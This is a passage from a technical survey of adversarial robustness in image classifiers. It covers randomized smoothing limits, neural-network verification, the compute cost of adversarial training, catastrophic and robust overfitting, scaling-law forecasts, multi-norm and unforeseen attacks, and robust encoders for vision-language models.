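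If 1% of the copies lie beyond that boundary, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by less than that, the centre of the cloud stays on the correct side, and so do more than half of the copies, so the top class still wins the vote. For any other f with the same p, the top class keeps winning up to at least the same distance. This radius is the largest that p alone can guarantee, because f could have exactly this flat boundary.

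### What smoothing gives up

The guarantee is for ℓ2 changes, and it shrinks when converted to ℓ∞. Changing each of d pixel values by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.8/255 on an ImageNet image. The ImageNet radius is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value.

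To cover the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 6.1. With p = 0.99, that requires noise with a standard deviation of 2.6. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so this noise would leave almost nothing of the picture to classify.

Changing the noise distribution doesn't solve this. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a distribution guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, the variance of its noise on nearly every pixel value must grow at least in proportion to the number of values. A method could avoid this limit only by using more information about f than its votes. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that smoothing methods had lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than deterministic certified training at radii of both 2/255 and 8/255.

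Smoothing does better in its own norm, though its certified accuracy still falls quickly with the radius. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) lists the results of Cohen and colleagues, which are for CIFAR-10:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 66% | 22% |

Cohen and colleagues also certified 49% accuracy on full-size ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This was a big advance in network and image size, but the matching ℓ∞ radius is only a third of one step in pixel value.

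The other drawback is the need for sampling. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender runs f on many noisy copies and uses statistics to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. The table shows the best case, in which every copy gets the same label, with σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% risk of error.

| Noisy copies | p is at least | Largest provable ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
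| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Covering every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, so even 10,000 unanimous votes would not be enough at this noise level. Each vote takes a full pass through the network. Covering perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet would take around 3 × 10³⁴ votes.

### The verification competition

Verifiers compete each year in VNN-COMP. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular problem sets and 9 further ones. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 regular problems, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The winning team had also proposed several of the problem sets. Kaulen and colleagues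 note that the best tools seem to be converging on the same approach. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next round for July 2026.

The networks differed enormously in size:

| Problem set | Task | Weights and other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | CIFAR-10, budget of 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 |
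| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classification | 138 million |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. Verification gets hard when many units are unstable, and their number depends on the budget and on how the network was trained as well as on its size. Some of the VGG-16 problems in the last row let the attacker change only one pixel, so that row doesn't settle how large a network can be. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

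A proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Even with the stricter of two rules for checking counterexamples, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. There were 62 such cases, but 55 came from a tool that relies on sampling and doesn't claim to give proofs. The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding. A long-term goal is to make each verifier output a proof that other programs can check.

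### Proved and measured accuracy at the same budget

The next table compares CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using the RobustBench leaderboard for the first and last rows.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top adversarially trained network | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| SortNet, Altstidl and colleagues | 54.75% | – | 41.78% |
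| Certified ReLU network, De Palma | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| Certified five-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The best certified figure is 32 points below the best measured one, and weak verifiers are not the main reason. The true robust accuracy of De Palma's network lies between 35.52% and 36.80%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 1.3 points. The true robust accuracy of the top network is much less certain and could be well below 73.71%. Current verifiers would probably prove very little about that network, since they failed on De Palma's much smaller adversarially trained network.

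That smaller network has the same design as the certified one and scores 41.62% under AutoAttack, only six points above the certified network's proved accuracy. Much of the remaining gap to the top network's 73.71% must come from the top network's greater size, its 300 million synthetic training images and its training method. SortNet's improvement of 1.4 points with ten million synthetic images suggests that certified training has so far gained much less from such resources. Certified training also loses more clean accuracy, 23 points in De Palma's comparison at 8/255.

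The guarantees are even weaker on larger images. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's network has a certified accuracy of 13.96% and a clean accuracy of 28.17%. The perturbation budget was 1/255, a quarter of what is usual for ImageNet, and verification runs took up to about 12 days.

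## Will more compute and data make robust training succeed?

Greater size and more training images helped the top CIFAR-10 network. Trying to make a network fully robust by adding more of both would take a lot of compute, because adversarial training is computationally demanding.

### Why each training step takes nine times the computation

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the work in one of their training steps, which used ten steps of PGD and the TRADES loss. Their unit is a forward pass, in which the network computes its output once. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Each backward pass in the attack takes only one unit, because it computes a gradient for the image and not for the weights.

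| Part of the training step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 20 |
| Output on the clean image, which the attack needs for comparison | 1 |
| Outputs on the clean and altered images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for both images, to update the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total is nine times that of ordinary training. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that training one large CIFAR-10 network in this way takes more than 16 days on a machine with four V100 graphics processors.

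### Free and one-step training

Free adversarial training, introduced in 2019, reduces computation by getting the gradients for the weights and the image from the same backward pass. It trains on the same batch for several steps in a row, using one gradient to update the weights and the other to update the attacker's change to the image.

One-step training computes a new attack for every batch but uses only a single step of the fast gradient sign method. By the count above, the attack takes two units and the whole training step takes five, which is less than twice the computation of ordinary training.

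On RobustBench, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 41.47% for a network from free training, 43.21% for one from one-step training, and 44.04% for the network that Mądry's group trained with seven PGD steps. The first two methods use less compute and, by the standards of the time, lose little robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely. Mądry's group, for example, trained a network that resisted the one-step attack but not PGD. Researchers call the sudden onset of this failure catastrophic overfitting. In an example from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a single pass through the training data). The network still resisted the one-step attack, so the training log showed no problem. A defender has to run a multi-step attack on held-out images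 during training to detect the collapse.

The failure is possible because a one-step attack tests only one point, at the edge of the budget. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 on a clean image, trails by 0.5 after a change of 4/255, and leads by 1 again after a change of 8/255. The one-step attack moves the full 8/255 in the direction that initially reduces the lead, so it misses the dip at 4/255. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the dip after two steps. Training on the one-step attack does not penalise the dip, because the loss is low at the only point the attack tests.

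Researchers still debate why training drifts into this state. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* attributes it to the weights moving in a direction that the training objective does not measure. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images that a network learns to respond to. In this case, the one-step attack would supply the pattern. Both accounts could be right, since one describes how the weights move and the other describes what the network has learned.

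The best-known remedy is to start the attack from a random point. *SORA* (2026) credits this to Wong and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that it can prevent the collapse. In the example above, such an attack will sometimes land in the dip, and the network then has to learn to remove the dip. A later method, N-FGSM, uses more noise and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. Other remedies penalise the network for abnormal responses to the attack or adapt the step size during training.

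*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10. Its own method, ℓp-FGSM, changes the norm that limits the training attack and adds no noise. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

| Training attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Clean accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step | 74.72% | 61.58% | 0.00% | 84.89% |
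| Random start | 71.47% | 54.85% | 35.77% | 80.14% |
| N-FGSM | 73.14% | 59.81% | 41.65% | 74.73% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 76.14% | 62.12% | 42.43% | 79.81% |

Plain one-step training works well at small perturbation budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, but collapses at the standard budget. The best remedy comes close to the PGD-trained network of 2017. However, the network trained with this remedy was 51.31% accurate under fifty-step PGD, nine points higher than under AutoAttack. Such a large gap may mean that its gradients are still partly masked.

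### Why robustness takes more data

A network trained against a perfect attack at every step can still learn to resist changes to its training images without learning to resist changes to new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require far more examples than clean accuracy.

A numerical version of their problem shows why. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and 10,000 features, each equal to the label plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 6. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier. The ideal weights are all 1. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5.

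| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 86% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

With one example, each weight is wrong by about 6. On a clean input these errors mostly cancel, and the average margin is 10,000. But an attacker can lower the margin by 0.5 times the absolute value of every weight, whether the weight reflects the label or only noise. The average absolute value is 4.9 instead of 1, so the attacker can lower the margin by about 24,000 in total. With 100 examples the average absolute value is 1.02, and the attacker can lower the margin by only about 5,100.

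Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow slowly with the number of features, d. One example can then be enough for 99% clean accuracy at any d, while the number needed for robustness against a fixed ε grows roughly in proportion to √d. No learning algorithm can avoid this growth on such data. But when the features are nearly black and white, as in MNIST, a classifier that first thresholds each feature doesn't need the extra examples.

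### Robust overfitting

In real networks, the shortage of data appears as robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training, which BETA largely avoided. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reported it on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Few researchers had been stopping adversarial training early, because ordinary training often continues to improve test accuracy long after the network fits its training images.

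Rice and colleagues matched the gains of nearly all the newer training methods by keeping the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training, which amounts to stopping early. Their network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, against 53.08% for the TRADES network, but it is wider. They also tried standard remedies for overfitting, such as regularisation and data augmentation (training on cropped or otherwise modified copies of the images). None, used alone, did significantly better than stopping early.

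Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting are different problems. In catastrophic overfitting, the network fails against attacks other than the one used in training, even on its training images. Training with a stronger attack prevents this. In robust overfitting, the network resists strong attacks on its training images but does worse on new images.

### Generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but an image generator can produce as many more as a defender wants. RobustBench lists the WideResNet-70-16 architecture at 57.14% robust accuracy without extra images, 64.20% with one million generated images and 66.10% with 100 million. The same architecture reaches 70.69% with 50 million images from a better generator. The training recipes also differ, so not all of the gain comes from the extra images.

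In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image network built on attention. They varied only the mix of real and generated images and measured the network's accuracy under forty steps of PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
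| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training on generated images raised both kinds of accuracy by 17 points, and the network did almost as well without the real ones. This is surprising because the generator was trained on CIFAR-10. That dataset's 50,000 images must therefore contain much more information about the classes than adversarial training extracts from them directly. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so other networks may gain less from generated images.

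### The CIFAR-10 record

The table traces the record through some of the main entries on RobustBench, at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
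| 2021 | Better data augmentation, additional photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Larger network, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 22 points up to 2021 and by 7 points over the next three years. The last entry still led the list in April 2026, and Bunzel found in July that none of the 98 defended networks on it was newer than 2024.

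At least one better result is missing from the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, which seems to be the highest published robust accuracy, and 95.76% on clean images. Their larger transformer reached 72.17% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, and five times as much training added the remaining 2.8 points.

CIFAR-100 is much further from a solution. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 500 per class instead of 5,000. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a network that also trained on 50 million generated images, though Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%.

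### Training on a billion web images

The highest ImageNet score in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255, for a transformer with the MeanSparse component. That may be too high, since a better attack lowered the scores of MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy, for a network not on the leaderboard. The network has a billion weights and was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images.

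Most of these pictures have a caption but no class label. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the network to give each attacked picture an embedding close to that of its caption, which they computed with a fixed text network. To make the run affordable, they split it into phases:

1. In a long first phase, the network sees 5.12 billion samples at only 84 by 84 pixels, and the attack takes two steps.
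2. In a much shorter phase, it sees 38.4 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, and the attack takes three steps.
3. A last phase of 6.4 million samples uses 336 by 336 pixels.

They checked these savings on a smaller transformer. Halving the width and height of the images in the first phase saved 75% of the computation and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in that phase made no difference to robustness, as long as the second phase used three. Leaving out the second phase reduced robust accuracy to 39.3%. A short period of strong attacks at the end therefore seems to provide much of the robustness that the original method got by using them throughout training.

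The full run used about 12 times the computation of the previous best network and gained 11.4 points. Without the savings it would have used about 250 times as much. Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest scale Wang and colleagues tried.

More varied images helped even when the amount of training stayed the same. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, was 1.4 points more robust than one trained on the same number of samples from the usual set of 1.3 million.

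### A formula for robustness

To estimate how far such gains could go, Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They used eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, and between 5 and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of their generators, some much better than others. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images:

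loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. Bartoldson and colleagues determined A, B, E, α and β from runs with the best generator. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E also depend on image quality, which they measured by a statistical distance between generated and real images, where 0 means a perfect generator.

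The fitted formula predicted the results for two generators that were left out of the fit. According to the formula, the best network size and the best number of images both grow roughly as the square root of the compute, so a hundred times as much compute calls for a network ten times as large and ten times as many images.

The previous record holder had 267 million weights, too many for the number of images it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The same approach with more compute produced the 73.71% record.

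The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. With a perfect generator, the formula predicts a loss of 0.53 after 10²⁵ operations, several thousand times the compute of the record run. The predicted loss never falls below E, which is 0.48 and corresponds to about 90% accuracy. Getting close to that accuracy would take around 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. Their largest runs used about 10²¹ operations, so this prediction extrapolates a billionfold beyond the data.

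### Images that no longer fit their labels

The ceiling could come from an error in the formula, or some attacked images might have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images, and the three people also classified the originals.

On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. If the people would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly despite the attack, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that people fail on about 10% of attacked images comes from this calculation.

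In only some of these failures has the attack changed what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four people who classified it gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the altered picture appeared to show an object of the wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

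Yang and colleagues' distance measurements could miss cases like the invalid images, because these are not in the dataset but lie within 8/255 of images that are. A classifier that agreed with people about the invalid images would count as wrong on the benchmark.

The study is small, and its three participants knew its purpose. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The attack targeted the network rather than the people, and attacking a different network would produce different images, so 90% is not a fixed limit of human vision. The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score may be partly luck.

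However, the study shows that the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. That explains only a small part of the problem, since the network still fails on about a fifth of the valid images.

### How the forecasts have fared

Debenedetti and colleagues made a different forecast in 2023. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps and other settings, with or without one million generated images. From the best network at each level of compute they obtained

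robust accuracy ≈ 50.86 × compute^0.01

so ten times more compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023. For their best network, which reached 60.14%, that is a gain of 1.4 points. Reaching 73.71% would take about 700 million times more compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached that level with roughly a few dozen times the compute of the largest of those runs. The formula fails as a forecast because it describes a fixed set of training recipes with at most a million generated images. Networks trained on 50 million had already passed 70% when the formula was published. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves noted that runs with generated images improved much faster with compute, and listed such images among the likely main causes of past progress.

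They also warn that the training recipes are fragile. They tried to reproduce the training of a network with a published robust accuracy of 63.58% but reached only 59.92%, despite carefully checking their code and settings. This difference of 3.7 points is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues has worked better at short range, since settings calculated from it produced a record. But it describes WideResNets, and a transformer has done better, with 74.97%. Nobody seems to have tested the 90% ceiling directly, and such a test is far off because the best network is 15 points below it. The ImageNet results don't contradict the ceiling, because robust accuracy is still lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 and a curve can rise for a long time before it levels off.

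### Does ordinary training data help?

Most large vision models never undergo adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) examined whether more ordinary data makes such models more robust. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and found that a tenfold increase in data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower.

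However, the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted model size and amount of data together, ten times more data lowered the attacks' success rate by only 0.46 points, against 12.5 points for ten times more weights. The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

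The attacks in this comparison were colour changes, geometric masks laid over the picture, artistic renderings and similar alterations. None used gradients, and most were plainly visible. The results therefore provide little evidence about the worst change within a small budget. Zimmerli and colleagues mention the 90% ceiling but did not test it, and they leave gradient attacks to future work.

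## Does a defence carry over to other attacks and other kinds of model?

Most of the networks described so far resist a small change to every pixel value. An attacker may instead change a few pixels a lot, rotate the picture slightly or put a sticker on it. Studies of several attacks at once usually add a third measure of size, the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. A common ℓ1 limit for CIFAR-10 is 12, which lets an attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids those changes but allows a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values, which has an ℓ1 norm of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 limit.

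### Why robustness to one norm can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a classifier sometimes can't resist both kinds of change. They used the problem in which Tsipras and colleagues found a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. In the numerical version given earlier, one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features average about +0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other.

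An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can reverse the sign of the weak features' average but not the sign of the strong feature. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, since changing it from +1 to −1 takes exactly 2, but spreading that budget over the weak features moves their average by only 0.0002, which is too little to reverse it.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy under ℓ∞ changes | Accuracy under ℓ1 changes |
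|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| The strong feature alone | 95% | 0% |

No classifier can avoid this. The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of inputs labelled +1, and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of inputs labelled −1. Both groups then have a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features that average −0.03, so they are indistinguishable, and any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. Averaged over the two attacks, accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, which a classifier can get by always giving the same answer.

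Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small shifts and rotations. The attacker hides the strong feature by moving it to one of N positions among the weak ones, and the upper limit on average accuracy approaches 50% as N grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

They point out that such simple problems may not resemble photographs, and the conflict they measured on CIFAR-10 was much milder. A network trained only against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 was 71.0% accurate against them, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ change and an ℓ1 change of about 7.8. Training on whichever of the two changes had the higher loss raised this to 61.1%. A network trained only against the ℓ1 changes reached 66.2% against them, so the trade-off lowered accuracy by about five points.

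An attacker can also combine two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against both ℓ∞ changes and rotations. It was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to pick one kind, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

### Training against three norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, thought that part of the difficulty lay in the attack used for training. The earlier methods ran a separate PGD attack for each norm and then trained on the worst result or on all of them. Maini and colleagues merged the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent:

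1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. Take the best step for each norm. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps are the usual ones, and the ℓ1 step changes only the few values with the largest gradients.
3. Project each of the three results back into its own budget.
4. Keep the one with the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The table gives their results for a small CIFAR-10 network, with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The last column, union accuracy, is the share of images the network classifies correctly under all the attacks.

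| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

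The network trained only on ℓ1 changes failed even against ℓ1 changes, because it resisted the gradient attack used in training but not attacks that use no gradients.

Multi steepest descent lost its advantage in later results by Croce and Hein, which *RAMP* (2024) lists. They used nearly the same budgets and the same kind of network. Multi steepest descent had a union accuracy of 43.9%, compared with 44.0% for training on the worst of three attacks, a simpler method that had probably just needed better tuning. *RAMP*'s own method, which also trains the network to give similar outputs under different attacks, reached 44.6%.

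Larger networks reach higher union accuracy. *RAMP* took a large CIFAR-10 network that had already been trained against ℓ∞ changes using extra photographs, and fine-tuned it to a union accuracy of 53.3%. Fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy against ℓ∞ changes alone from 65.87% to 54.7%. On ImageNet, the best union accuracy was 29.1%.

Progress since then has been slow. *S2O* (2026) added a penalty on correlations between weights to *RAMP*'s method and gained less than one percentage point, reaching 59.9% with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 37.5% with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1.5 for ℓ2. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mixture of specialist networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for multi steepest descent.

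These results suggest that the RobustBench leaderboard overstates how robust models are in general. Talluri tested ten of its models under several norms and found that accuracy under each model's worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞ attacks. Models trained against ℓ∞ changes were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

### Attacks nobody trained for

A defender can't list every attack in advance, and each attack added to training takes more computation. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore built six attacks meant only for testing. Two add fog or snow to the image in a pattern optimised to cause an error. Three others add a striped texture, warp the image, or change it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The sixth is an ℓ1 attack.

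Each network's score against an attack is its accuracy across six attack strengths, as a percentage of the accuracy of the best network trained specifically against that attack. The table shows networks trained with increasing ℓ∞ budgets on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
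| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carries over, since ℓ∞ training tripled the score against unseen attacks. But beyond a training budget of 8/255, models that were more robust to ℓ∞ changes were less robust to other attacks. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 32/255, clean accuracy fell by about a sixth and the score against unseen attacks fell by a quarter, so lower clean accuracy explains only part of the decline. Training against ℓ2 changes carried over better, with a best score of 50.7.

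Training against several norms also helps a little. *RAMP* tested CIFAR-10 networks on six attacks they had not seen, including fog, snow and changes to a few pixels. The share of images classified correctly under all six attacks was 19.1% after ℓ∞ training, 24.4% after training on the worst of several norms, and 26.1% with *RAMP*'s method. A network designed to handle natural corruptions such as blur was 91.1% accurate on those corruptions, but classified no images correctly under all six attacks. High accuracy on random corruptions is therefore a poor sign that a network can withstand optimised attacks.

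*MultiRobustBench* (2023) made the widest comparison, testing 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but against the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing.

A limit on how much each pixel may change does not cover patch attacks, which replace part of an image entirely. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels takes up 5% of an ImageNet picture, and the attacker can draw anything inside it. Someone can print the patch and stick it on an object, which makes it more practical than a faint change to the whole scene. Defenders often try to detect patches, but the detectors have trouble with unfamiliar ones. According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), most of the convolutional networks that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for this task did not generalise. The paper also combines patches with ordinary image noise,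 so that a defence has to handle both together.

### When a classifier ignores too much

Robust training requires the same answer throughout the allowed set Δ, which is right only if the true class is the same throughout Δ. Training with a budget large enough to include every attack anyone could think of can therefore teach the model wrong answers, because Δ may then include perturbations that change the true class.

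Suppose a classifier has to tell day from night by the average brightness of a scene, and the true dividing line is 0.5. A picture with a brightness of 0.52 shows day. If a defender requires robustness to changes of up to 0.1, the classifier must answer "day" for every brightness from 0.42 to 0.62, although anything below 0.5 is night. This makes the classifier too insensitive, so an attacker can darken the scene to 0.45 and it will still answer "day".

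A classifier can fail by reacting to a change that doesn't matter or by ignoring one that does, and reducing one error can increase the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) is about this conflict. The conflict already affects results slightly at the usual budgets, because when a network keeps the original label on one of the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, the benchmark counts it as a success. Combining several norms or raising their budgets can only increase the number of such images.

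### Where robust models and people disagree

Robust training does not constrain where a classifier's boundaries lie outside the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust classifiers still place those boundaries where people do. They used four robust ImageNet models with accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. For each pair of models, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and adjusted the input of an image generator until one model confidently classified the picture as a lion and the other confidently classified it as a race car.

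They made 1,008 such images, using eight classes. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. The images were often strange, but a participant's choice matched the majority judgement of the others 85.0–86.8% of the time. The models matched the participants' choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time, which is about chance. They did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

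These last figures had to average 50% across the four models, because the two models that disagree about an image can't both match a participant's choice. One model could still have done much better than the rest, but none did. Reznik and colleagues simulated the case where one model does, and found that a model with the same category boundaries as people would have matched 85.5–87.9% of choices.

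The other comparisons don't have this constraint. Each of the four models matched people's choices 64.6–72.0% of the time on images designed to make two of the other models disagree. Another seventeen robust models, which weren't used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these seventeen, the more robust models did not agree with people noticeably more often.

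These results weaken the hope that a network trained to ignore tiny changes will come to categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues say that they do not show a failure of robustness within a norm limit, because the images did not have to be close to any natural photograph. Robust models share some sensitivities with people, as earlier studies had found, but the new results suggest that this likeness is partial and that better scores on RobustBench will not necessarily increase it.

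### Robust image encoders

Adversarial training carries over fairly well from classifiers to vision-language models. In many of these, a language model receives the image as embeddings from a CLIP encoder. An attacker can run PGD through the encoder as on a classifier, and attacks computed on public encoders also work against production models.

A defender can make the encoder robust without labels and without retraining the language model. If e₀ is the original encoder and e the new one, adversarial fine-tuning solves

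minimise over the weights of e: the average of [ max over δ in Δ of ‖e(x + δ) − e₀(x)‖² ]

This is the min-max problem again, with a distance between embeddings as the loss. The new encoder learns to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean version, so the language model can use the embeddings as before.

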